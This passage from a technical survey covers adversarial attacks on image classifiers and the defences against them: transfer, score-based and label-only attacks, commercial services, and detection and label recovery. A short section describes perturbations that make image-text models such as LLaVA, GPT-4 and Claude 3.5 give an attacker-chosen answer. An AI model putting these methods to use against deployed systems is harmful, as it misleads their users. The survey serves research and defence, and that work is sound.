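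Targeted transfer had a reputation for being extremely difficult until Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that much of the difficulty came from stopping too early. They used the same three techniques, ran the attacks for up to 300 iterations, and replaced cross-entropy with the simplest possible loss:

loss = −logit of the target

When targeted adversarial images were made using ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, the attack with cross-entropy loss got DenseNet-121 to rank the target label first on 26.9% of images after 20 iterations and 42.6% after 300. With the logit loss, the success rate rose from 29.3% to 72.5% over the same range. The success rates of untargeted attacks levelled off after far fewer iterations.

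Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient, which shrinks towards zero under cross-entropy as the target's probability approaches 1, while the logit loss always pushes the target's logit up with the same weight. But the gradient's size can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's update formula rescales each gradient and then uses only the sign of the accumulated total. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) points to the gap between the target's logit and those of the other classes. Under cross-entropy, this gap grows quickly in the first few iterations and then levels off, while under the logit loss it keeps growing. The larger the gap, the more differently the second network can respond before the target loses first place.

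Targeted relative cross-entropy is almost the same as the logit loss, because the logits average close to zero. The results are also similar. Relative cross-entropy reaches 70.2% on DenseNet-121 and 9.3% on Inception v3, compared with 72.5% and 9.4% for the logit loss.

An attacker who relies on transfer can't tell when to stop. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK* that targeted attacks succeeded on the surrogate almost immediately, but their success rate on the unseen network kept rising long afterwards. For one attack with momentum and random resizing, that rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

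Zhao and colleagues then chose target labels from different places in the ranking of the unaltered image. The table shows the share of images for which the unseen network ranked the target first.

| Target's starting rank | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200 | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
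| 800 | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

In transfer attacks, the target label's starting rank affects success all the way down the list. In white-box attacks, it made little difference below the top of the ranking, at least when the attack had enough iterations. When transfer attacks use the logit loss, most of the decline in success comes after rank 200. The choice of target can also reverse a comparison between attacks, because cross-entropy is the best of the three losses when the target is the runner-up and the worst at every other rank tested.

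Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels with a confidence of at least 50%. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the correct label was missing from the list, and a targeted attack as successful if the target label appeared anywhere in it. This makes the untargeted goal harder than usual and the targeted goal easier. Even so, the logit attack succeeded 51% of the time when untargeted and only 18% when targeted.

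### Targeted transfer in 2025 and 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) is a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, most of them computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. It includes several attacks in both untargeted and targeted forms. STM mixes the image with restyled copies of itself, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, L2T learns which transformations to apply, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations. Each table cell gives the untargeted success rate, then the targeted one.

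| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 90.2% / 14.9% | 88.3% / 19.6% | 56.7% / 3.4% | 77.5% / 14.5% | 49.0% / 0.0% |
| BSR | 96.8% / 27.2% | 90.8% / 15.1% | 54.3% / 4.4% | 84.7% / 29.2% | 44.8% / 0.0% |
| L2T | 95.1% / 80.5% | 90.7% / 79.4% | 63.2% / 41.5% | 86.4% / 84.3% | 48.6% / 0.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% / 19.7% | 98.7% / 27.3% | 90.6% / 13.0% | 96.3% / 24.8% | 60.9% / 45.2% |

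On Swin, a transformer network, L2T's targeted rate is almost as high as its untargeted rate, and its average targeted rate is higher than that of every method in the benchmark designed specifically for targeted attacks. On Visformer, another transformer, L2T's targeted rate is higher than its untargeted rate (93.6% against 88.0%). That would be impossible for the same altered images, so the two halves of the table probably use different settings.

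The adversarially trained network resists nearly all targeted transfer, with OPS the clear exception. Its untargeted rates are hard to interpret because attacks that transfer poorly to other models still score about 40% against it, which suggests that the network would misclassify many of these photographs without any attack.

Some newer results are lower. The logit attack reached its target on VGG-16 62.7% of the time in 2020 but 22.8% in the 2026 benchmark. In that benchmark, it succeeded on only 57.2% of images even on the surrogate. The benchmark's recommended setup uses newer ResNet weights, which are more robust, and saves altered images in an ordinary file format before testing them. Either change could lower the rate.

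Some attacks no longer limit themselves to small changes to the image. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses ResNet-50 to guide an image generator and counts an attack as successful when the target label is among an unseen classifier's top five. Its three methods had average success rates of 21% to 30% across five classifiers.

### Image-text models as surrogates and victims

An attacker may not have a surrogate trained on the same classes as the victim. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP, which can score any class that the attacker can name. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. The attack compares two differences:

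- the embedding of the altered image minus that of the original image
- the embedding of the target's name minus that of the original class's name

It adjusts the perturbation until the first difference points in the direction of the second and away from the other classes. Using differences cancels out peculiarities of the training photographs, such as a blue tint. The result is a single perturbation that the attacker can add to any photograph.

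With "hen" as the target and a budget of 32/255, the perturbation put hen first on 69.7% of images and in the top five on 95.5%, averaged over seven families of ImageNet networks. On Swin, it put hen first on only 40.8% of images but in the top five on 99.7%, so when hen was not first, it was almost always still in the top five. Xu and colleagues attribute these near misses to similar classes such as rooster and partridge. They tested only one target on ImageNet, and a target with fewer look-alikes might give a smaller gap between the top-one and top-five rates.

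They also submitted 100 altered photographs to each of several commercial services, with the perturbation limit lowered to 16/255. The attack succeeded on up to 84% of the images with image search engines and up to 80% with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, both since superseded. In the published example, "junglefowl" and "Wyandotte", a breed of chicken, counted as matches for "hen".

When the victim is itself an image-text model, a strong attack can produce the attacker's chosen answer almost as often as it fools the model. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) tested this on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. A basic version of the attack fooled LLaVA on 67.7% of images and produced the chosen answer on 27.6%. The full version raised these rates to 99.6% and 96.4%.

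Attacks transfer less reliably between models of different designs. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank captions for an image, or images for a caption. Attacks computed on one version of CLIP displaced the correct match from first place in about 84% of cases on another version, but in only 32% and 50% on ALBEF, a different image-text model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026; not the paper by Zhao and colleagues with the same main title) also checks whether the correct match has dropped out of the top ten, which is the untargeted, unordered top-k goal applied to search results.

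### Plausible confusions or shared features?

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many transferred errors are plausible misclassifications rather than real successes for the attacker. They doubt that confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign. Their rankings support this argument for dogs, but much less for mechanisms and weapons, where most new labels came from the original top five yet belonged to a different group. Image damage alone doesn't explain the errors either, since random noise transferred significantly worse than computed perturbations in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*.

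The other explanation is that networks learn some of the same features, which an attack can imitate. Zhao and colleagues started from random noise, removed the limit on the perturbation, and obtained images with recognisable patterns of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that people can also understand, whereas untargeted transfer can exploit features that are meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) likewise suggests that transferable perturbations may carry real information about the target class.

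The evidence favours shared features as the reason targeted attacks transfer to unseen networks. The least-likely class ranked first on 52.8% of images, which would be unlikely if an attack could only cause mistakes the network was already close to making.

For untargeted transfer, both explanations can be true, because classes that look alike share features. Ozbulak and colleagues also aimed their attacks at a chosen class on the surrogate, and they did not count an image as untargeted transfer if the unseen network gave that class. Many of the attacks they did count may have weakened the correct label on the unseen network without strengthening the target enough to rank it first, like the attack that aimed at mask and produced turnstone. If so, the high share of top-five errors partly reflects how weak targeted transfer was in 2021, and the same measurement with an attack like L2T could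 give a much lower figure.

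## What does an attacker gain from seeing lower-ranked scores?

An attacker without a surrogate can send images to the classifier itself and learn from the replies. The number of images this takes depends on how much of the ranking the interface returns. Three kinds of interface would answer the redshank photograph like this:

| Interface | Reply |
|---|---|
| All scores | redshank 0.654, turnstone 0.241, dowitcher 0.089, crane 0.012, mask 0.004 |
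| Top-k feedback, k = 3 | redshank 0.654, turnstone 0.241, dowitcher 0.089 |
| Label only | redshank |

Real services don't always fit one of these types. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite Google Photos, which attached labels to pictures without any scores. Google Cloud Vision returned a short list of labels with scores, but the scores didn't add up to 1. Suya and colleagues consider top-k feedback the most likely case for a deployed classifier. Cloud Vision chooses from tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each.

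### How the replies reveal a direction

Suppose the attacker sees all five scores and wants "mask" in first place. They add a faint random pattern u to the photograph, and mask's probability comes back as 0.0041. They subtract the same pattern, and it comes back as 0.0039. Moving along u therefore helps a little. A second pattern gives 0.0038 when added and 0.0043 when subtracted, so its opposite helps more. Ilyas and colleagues add up many such patterns, each weighted by the difference it made:

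estimated gradient = sum over n patterns u of [P(image + σu) − P(image − σu)] × u / (2σn)

Here P is the target's probability and σ is a small number that keeps the patterns faint. The attacker then takes a PGD step using the estimated gradient instead of the true one.

Testing every pixel value separately would give a more accurate gradient, but it would take 536,406 queries per step on the 299 by 299 images that Inception v3 takes as input. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies per step. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient, but the estimate only has to point in approximately the right direction.

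Other attacks don't use gradients. Square Attack, the only one of these in AutoAttack, changes a randomly placed square of the image. It keeps the change only if the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score shrinks.

When the classifier returns scores for only the top three classes, a targeted attacker can't see whether a change to the image raises the probability of the target class, mask, until mask reaches rank 3. Mask's probability still moves between 0.0039 and 0.0041, but both replies list only redshank, turnstone and dowitcher. The attacker can work out that the unlisted classes share about 0.016 of the probability, but not which of them gained.

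An untargeted attacker doesn't have this problem. Suya and colleagues point out that most untargeted score-based attacks need only the correct label's score, which stays visible because that label ranks first until the attack succeeds. But an attacker who wants to push the correct label far down the ranking does have the problem, because once redshank drops out of the visible three, the attacker can't tell whether it is fourth or last.

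### Starting from an image of the target

Ilyas and colleagues got around the blindness by reversing the attack. Their partial-information attack begins with a photograph of the target class, on which the target is already in the visible list, and gradually turns it into the photograph the attacker wants to disguise. For the redshank, it would work as follows:

- Take a photograph of a mask and clip each pixel value to within 0.5 of the redshank photograph's value.
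- Estimate the gradient of mask's probability from queries and take a step that raises it.
- Tighten the limit on the distance from the redshank photograph, as long as mask remains in the visible list.
- If even a very small step would lose mask from the list, loosen the limit again and tighten it more slowly from then on.
- Stop when the image is within the perturbation budget and mask is first.

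The method works even when k = 1, but then mask has to hold first place throughout.

Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score for interfaces that return ranked labels without scores. They add random noise to the current image many times and average k minus the target label's rank, where k is the number of labels returned. If the interface returns three labels and the target, "mask", ranks second on 30 noisy copies and third on the other 20, the average is 0.6. A small improvement to the image may raise this average even when the target's rank on the image itself stays the same. The attack uses the average in place of the target's probability.

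All the tests were targeted attacks on Inception v3, with random target classes and an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. In the last two rows, the attacker saw only the top-ranked entry.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| First label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| First label | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all but one of the 1,000 scores roughly quadrupled the number of queries, and hiding the last score multiplied it by another 54. Most of the second increase probably comes from the substitute score, which takes 50 queries to compute, while a real score takes one. Clarifai, a commercial service, charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all scores visible, $119 with one score and $6,500 with none.

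Ilyas and colleagues also ran the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, using a photograph of skiers and the target "dog", which wasn't in the service's list for the original. They started from a photograph of a dog and ended with an image that looks like the skiers, within a budget of 0.1. The service labelled it "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. The next labels, "snow", "arctic" and "winter", still described the ski slope.

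### One attack among 164

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks published up to 2023 and found only one designed for top-k feedback, the partial-information attack, so they built a second by adapting Square Attack. Like the first, it starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original image while keeping the target in the visible list. A fixed rule for when to tighten the limit had made the attack less effective, so they replaced the rule with a threshold that halves after ten consecutive unsuccessful iterations.

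In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, the adapted Square Attack did much better than the partial-information attack as the number of queries grew. But it mostly did worse than SignFlip, a 2020 attack that also keeps the target in first place but uses only the label.

An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so the best possible attack with the score is at least as good as the best one without it. The result doesn't show that the score is worthless, only that nobody had yet found a good way to use a single score in a targeted attack, while researchers had spent years improving attacks that use labels alone. The 54-fold gap between the last two rows of the 2018 table is between one method and a slow variant of itself, and a better label-only method removed the score's advantage altogether.

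Seeing all the scores clearly helps an attacker a lot. For targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report a 20% success rate for the best label-only attack and nearly 100% for the best attack that uses all the scores. Both kinds of attack have been studied extensively, so the gap is less likely to come from neglect of one of them. The benefit of seeing five or ten scores lies somewhere in between, but these experiments don't show where.

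### GSBA-K: using scores to change several places

Reza and colleagues use scores for a harder goal, the unordered top-k attack. In their GSBA-K, "top-k" describes the goal. The feedback is the full list of probabilities. The attack has three stages:

- Estimate gradients from the original image outwards until the image meets the goal, then search back along the line to the original to find the boundary.
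- Estimate the gradient at that boundary point.
- Follow a semicircular path, guided by the gradient, to a boundary point closer to the original image, and repeat from there.

The noise patterns are smooth, low-frequency ones, which leaves fewer directions to explore.

In the untargeted form, the attack needs one number for each noisy image:

F = probability of the k-th highest wrong class − probability of the correct label

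For the redshank photograph and k = 3, the third-highest wrong class is crane, so F = 0.012 − 0.654 = −0.642. F becomes positive when three wrong classes outrank redshank. At the boundary, the estimated gradient is the sum of the noise patterns, each multiplied by its F.

The targeted form is more delicate, because a pattern can help one chosen label and hurt another. For each pattern z, the attack checks how much each target's probability changed. If the noisy image meets the goal, it keeps only the targets whose probability rose, and if the image fails, only those whose probability fell. Then

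estimated gradient = sum over patterns z of (number of targets kept) × (sum of their changes) × z

Reza and colleagues give an example with three targets whose probabilities at the boundary are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. All three noisy images below meet the goal.

| Probabilities after adding the pattern | Targets kept | Sum of their changes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.07, 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
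| 0.09, 0.07, 0.15 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The formula ignores the first pattern, which lowered every target, and gives the third three times the weight of the second.

For comparison, Reza and colleagues also adapted Square Attack to the same goals. The table gives success rates against ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries and change the image by an L2 distance of up to 2. Targeted attacks could use up to 40,000 queries and an L2 distance of up to 4, which is about a third of the distance produced by changing every value by 8/255.

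| k | Untargeted, Square Attack | Untargeted, GSBA-K | Targeted, Square Attack | Targeted, GSBA-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 94.6% | 79.6% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 83.7% | 52.4% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 77.3% | 31.8% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 72.3% | 19.7% | 63.4% |

GSBA-K's lead depends on having many queries. With 1,000 queries and an L2 budget of 4, the adapted Square Attack did slightly better in the untargeted tests at every k. The targeted tests would probably have been harder with unrelated target labels. They used the first k labels of another photograph, which were usually related to each other.

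Just finding a perturbation of any size that achieves the goal takes thousands of queries. In a test on 100 images, GSBA-K needed a median of about 1,800 queries to put one target label first and 5,700 to put five target labels in the first five places. Those first successes had L2 perturbations of about 10 and 17, so the attack has to spend many more queries shrinking them.

Reza and colleagues also attacked a network trained to name several objects in one picture. It uses the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2012, a much smaller collection than ImageNet. They chose the target labels by rank on the unaltered image. With 40,000 queries and an L2 budget of 4, the success rates were

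| Target labels | k = 1, Square Attack | k = 1, GSBA-K | k = 2, Square Attack | k = 2, GSBA-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked wrong labels | 94% | 96% | 66% | 83% |
| Random wrong labels | 58% | 75% | 15% | 53% |
| Lowest-ranked labels | 28% | 63% | 3% | 53% |

As in the white-box tests, low-ranked targets look hardest for the weaker attack. For GSBA-K with k = 2, random and lowest-ranked labels were equally hard. Each figure is based on 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

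In the design experiments, when k was 1, every way of using the probabilities beat a version of the attack that used only whether each noisy image met the goal. For larger k, one obvious method, adding up the changes in all the targets' probabilities, did worse than using no probabilities. The total can rise when one target's probability increases a lot, even if another target falls out of the first k places.

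The targeted form of GSBA-K couldn't run on Google Cloud Vision as designed, because it needs the targets' probabilities from the first query. The untargeted form needs less information, because the correct label is at about rank k or k + 1 near the boundary. A service that showed six scores might therefore give an attacker most of what they need to push the correct label out of the top five.

### Hiding, rounding and altering the scores

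A service can return only the label, which hides the scores from attackers but also from customers who want to choose among several suggestions or know when the classifier is unsure.

Rounding the scores is a milder defence. With whole percentages, mask's scores of 0.0039 and 0.0041 both appear as 0%, so the attacker learns nothing from comparing them. Rounding hides less near the top of the ranking. An attacker can use stronger noise, so that redshank's score drops from 65% to 63%, or start from a photograph of the target class, so that the target's score is already high. Rounding probably makes attacks slower and less precise without stopping them.

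*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence, AAA, that returns false scores. AAA keeps the label but changes the reported lead of the top class over the runner-up, measured in logits. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6 and, within each interval, reports a larger lead when the true lead is smaller. Redshank's true lead of 1 would appear as about 5, and a lead of 0.5 as about 5.5. An attacker who has halved the true lead therefore sees the reported lead grow and discards the change.

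On an ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255, Square Attack with 2,500 queries reduced accuracy from 77.1% to 9.3% without a defence and to 62.5% with AAA. An adversarially trained network kept 51.1% accuracy under attack, but reached 66.3% on unaltered images. AAA had almost no effect on accuracy on unaltered images, and it added about 0.15 milliseconds per image in a test on CIFAR-10.

AAA seems to do little harm to honest users by the measure that Chen and colleagues chose. Besides changing the top label's lead, it adjusts that label's reported confidence to match how often the classifier is right. The average mismatch fell from 5.4 to 4.3 percentage points. But this measure covers only the top label. A user who also reads the second label would see turnstone far behind redshank when their original scores were close, and in another photograph a second label that was far behind could appear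 close. The defence therefore suits a service whose users look only at the top label better than one that offers a list of suggestions.

An attacker who suspects the trick can move against the reported scores. When Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 queries, it cut accuracy under AAA from 81.4% to 57.3%. Their second version, in which the reported lead follows a wave, kept accuracy at 76.4%. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke both versions by alternately lowering the reported lead until progress stopped and raising it until progress stopped again.

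The replacement makes the reported lead jump between two lines, one that falls as the true lead shrinks and one that rises. With the published settings, redshank's true lead of 1 would appear as 2.5, a lead of 0.9 as 1.53 and a lead of 0.8 as 2.36. An attacker who cuts the true lead from 1 to 0.9 sees a big improvement and accepts it. From there, every further step looks like a setback unless it changes the label.

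The next table gives the accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, on images it classified correctly before the attack. Each attack is a version of Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05.

| Attack | No defence | AAA, first version | AAA, wave version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reverses when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
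| Sometimes accepts a worse score | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues take 66.3% as their defence's worst case, but the attack that produced it was weak, since it left even the undefended network at 61.5%. A better attack on the new defence may well exist. Fu and colleagues also prove that the standard attack has very little chance of success against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. However, the proof applies only when the top label's true lead is at least one full interval, which is 6 in these tests, so it wouldn't cover the redshank photograph, whose lead is 1.

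### Label-only attacks and commercial services

None of these defences moves a decision boundary, so the classifier labels every image as before and an attacker who ignores the scores is unaffected. Fu and colleagues say that their method neither helps nor harms in that case, and Chen and colleagues say the same about transfer attacks. In 2022, Chen and colleagues considered this a minor gap because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, while score-based attacks needed dozens.

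That argument is weaker now. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports label-only attacks on four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, that needed about 10 to 20 queries. The strongest earlier method needed tens or hundreds. The perturbation budget in the Tencent test was large, at 0.1 (about 26/255). These query counts don't apply to targeted attacks, which are harder.

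Surrogate models also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. When Suya and colleagues used four surrogates to compute a starting image for Square Attack, the average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, with all scores visible. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates and a perturbation limit of 12/255 to change Google Cloud Vision's top label on 91% of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries. *DP-TRAE* (2025) aimed to mislead the first three categories returned by Baidu's service and succeeded on 92% of 50 images. Many of those images fooled the service before the attack had used all its queries, because the perturbation computed on a surrogate was already strong enough.

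Some recent attacks exploit visible scores. *GreedyPixel* (2025) lowered the correct class's score on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, sometimes to zero, using at most 400 queries. It changed fewer than 50 pixels per image, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The attack needed only the correct class's score, and that class was in the list from the start.

In these tests on commercial services, the attackers mostly wanted to remove a label, and lower-ranked scores are of little use for that. Hiding those scores should matter most against an attacker who has no good surrogate and wants to force in a label from outside the list, as in the skier example. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine image handling, such as compression, can also significantly weaken black-box attacks, whatever scores the service returns.

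## What do lower-ranked scores tell a defender?

A defender can use the scores to detect an attacked image or to recover its correct label. Detection is enough for some systems, such as a photo service that can refuse suspicious uploads. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a case where it isn't enough. A self-driving car needs to know what a sign was before the attack. If the car discards the image of a stop sign because it looks attacked, it drives past the sign. If it stops at every suspicious sign, it will also stop at tampered speed limit signs.

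### Taking the second-ranked class

The simplest way to recover the correct label is to take the class at rank 2, because an attack that stops at the nearest decision boundary leaves the correct label there. The table applies this rule to the redshank photograph. "Confident turnstone" is a new outcome with logits of 8 for turnstone, 4 for dowitcher and 2 for redshank, which give turnstone a probability of 98%.

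| Outcome | Reported label | Second-ranked class | Does the rule recover redshank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | turnstone | redshank | yes |
| Mask first | mask | redshank | yes |
| Confident turnstone | turnstone | dowitcher | no |
| Redshank last | turnstone | dowitcher | no |
| Chosen three | mask | crane | no |
| Unaltered image | redshank | turnstone | no |

The rule can still work when the wrong label has high confidence. If mask's logit rose to 10 and the others stayed the same, mask would have a probability of 99% and redshank would still be second. But many attacks that reach high confidence also push the correct label below other classes. An ordered top-k attack with k of at least 2 always defeats the rule, because the attacker also chooses a wrong label for second place.

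The last row of the table is a problem for any defender who can't tell which images are attacked. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacked, and a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 attacked images and 999 unaltered ones. Using the second-ranked class for every flagged image would correct at most 99 labels and replace nearly all of the 999 correct labels with wrong ones.

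A defender who knows which label an attack usually produces can switch to the second-ranked class only when that label comes first. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes an entry to an attack-and-defence competition. One attack made classifiers label most images "jigsaw puzzle", and the entrants tested a defence that took the second class only when the first was "jigsaw puzzle".

### How often the correct label stays near the top

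Mopuri and colleagues introduced the fooling rate at rank k to compare attacks, but it also measures how well the second-place rule works. Subtracting the rate at k = 2 from the rate at k = 1 gives the share of images on which the old label is ranked second. In their tests, DeepFool almost always swapped the top two labels, so the rule would have recovered nearly every old label.

*On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) reports top-1 and top-5 accuracy for ResNet-50 on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Subtracting top-1 from top-5 accuracy gives the share of images whose correct label ranks second to fifth, which is an upper limit on how often the second-place rule can be right.

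| Attack | Correct label first | Correct label second to fifth | Correct label among five guesses from the new label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 30.7% | – |
| DeepFool | 42.5% | 40.1% | 36.5% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 16.7% | 47.3% | 32.8% |
| FGSM, random target | 0.1% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| FGSM, least-likely class | 0.0% | 0.7% | 15.4% |

After a targeted attack, a defender can learn very little from the top of the ranking. With random targets, the correct label was outside the top five on about 91% of images.

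DeepFool probably failed to change the label on many images. The network had misclassified 45.7% of the photographs before the attack, so if DeepFool had changed every label, it would have had to correct almost all of those errors by accident to produce the 42.5% accuracy in the table.

The last column comes from a method that ignores the attacked image's lower ranks. The defender first collects images altered by the same attack and groups them by their new label. For each group, the defender averages the probabilities the classifier gave to the unaltered versions. If most of the images that became "turnstone" had been redshanks, the defender's first guess for the next attacked image labeled "turnstone" is "redshank".

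This works to some extent because attacks produce some labels more often than others. Untargeted FGSM moved the old runner-up into first place on 41% of images. The least-likely class is also fairly predictable from the original label, so when an attack targets that class, the method's five guesses contain the correct label on 15.4% of images, compared with 0.7% for the classifier's own top five. Random targets follow no pattern, so the method does no better than guessing. For untargeted FGSM, the classifier's own ranking is a better source of the correct label than the method. Forcing the attack to reach a probability above 0.9 also weakened the pattern. On AlexNet, the share of images with the old label among the five guesses fell from 37.3% to 21.6%.

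A defender can also train a model to correct the logits of attacked images, but what it learns depends on the attack used in training. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports that a corrector trained on DeepFool images relied heavily on the correct label's own logit, which DeepFool leaves high. It failed on PGD images, where that logit no longer reliably indicates the correct label. A corrector trained on PGD images also used other classes' logits and worked relatively well on DeepFool images.

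### Pushing the image back over the boundary

Morimoto and colleagues recover the label by attacking the image a second time. They assume a detector has already flagged the image. They use FGSM, I-FGSM or DeepFool to lower the score of the reported label, stop as soon as the label changes, and take the new label as their guess.

With untargeted attacks, the guess was right on at least 91% of images for each of seven attacks and three image collections. On ImageNet, the first I-FGSM attack moved the images by an average L2 distance of 0.235, and a second I-FGSM attack changed the label after moving them only 0.001. The attacked images therefore lay just past a boundary, which is the easiest case for both this method and the second-place rule.

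Targeted attacks were harder to undo. Morimoto and colleagues aimed them at the classes ranked second to fifth on the unaltered image. The table gives the share of ImageNet labels recovered when FGSM was the second attack.

| First attack | Target at rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
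| HopSkipJump (label-only) | 72.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 51.7% |
| FGSM | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |

Suppose a targeted attack on the redshank photograph stops with logits of 4.1 for mask, 4 for turnstone and 3 for redshank. Lowering mask's score slightly makes the classifier report "turnstone", so the method returns a wrong label, as the second-place rule would. Morimoto and colleagues found cases like this, in which a third class lay between the attacked image and its original class. In other cases the second attack went in the wrong direction.

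FGSM did worst, probably because its single step moves the image much further from the original. Its average L2 perturbation grew from 2.4 for the runner-up to 23.6 for the fifth-ranked class, while I-FGSM's stayed below 0.34. The tests didn't include targets below fifth place, so they don't measure recovery after an attack on the least-likely class.

### A statistical test on logit differences

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) use one statistic both to detect an attack and to recover the correct label. They add random noise to the image many times and measure how the logits change. The logits of an attacked image tend to drift back towards the correct label, because the perturbation is tuned to that exact image and noise partly undoes it. The drift is usually too small to put the correct label first again, but it can still show up in the differences between logits.

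The test works as follows:

- For each class z, measure how much z's logit gains on the reported label's logit when noise is added, averaged over many noisy copies.
- Subtract the average gain for the same pair of classes on unaltered images, and divide by the standard deviation of those gains.
- Flag the image if the result for any class exceeds that pair's threshold.
- To correct the label, choose the class that exceeds its threshold by the most.

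The second step is needed because some pairs of classes, such as look-alikes, may shift more than others even without an attack. The thresholds limit false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 1%.

Suppose an attack has made the classifier label the redshank photograph "mask". Suppose also that the usual gain for both birds on unaltered photographs of masks is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Class | Mask's lead before noise | Mask's average lead with noise | Gain | Standardised gain |
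|---|---|---|---|---|
| turnstone | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 |
| redshank | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 |

If both thresholds are 2.5, only redshank exceeds its threshold, so the test flags the image and changes the label to "redshank". This correction depends on how the lower-ranked scores move, not on their order. Turnstone is second both before and after the noise, so the second-place rule would have given the wrong answer.

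In 2019, the test gave these results against PGD. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Images and network | Attacked images detected | Unaltered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

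A more elaborate version of the correction feeds the standardised gains into a second classifier, which Roth and colleagues trained on PGD images. It raised the WideResNet's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. On the seven-layer network, it also recovered many labels after the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was not used in training, but accuracy was lower, at 77.9%. Roth and colleagues give no correction results for ImageNet.

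They also checked whether the test merely picks out images close to a boundary, and found that it doesn't. The PGD images were on average slightly further from the nearest boundary than the unaltered ones (0.37 versus 0.27). In this respect they are very different from the images that Morimoto and colleagues recovered, and a method that depends on the attack stopping just past a boundary may do worse on the PGD images.

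### Why the attacker must know the detector

All of these detection rates come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Attackers who know how a detector works have often defeated it, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) demonstrated this for ten detection methods. The detectors tested here rely on a side effect of the attack. An attacker who learns about the detector will look for perturbations without that side effect, and these tests don't show whether any exist.

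When Roth and colleagues tested attackers who knew their method, detection on the WideResNet fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, false alarms rose to 4.5%, and accuracy on attacked images after correction fell to 56.0%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes later white-box work that exposed flaws in the test, so even these figures were too favourable. That work traced the flaws to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

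### A detector from 2026

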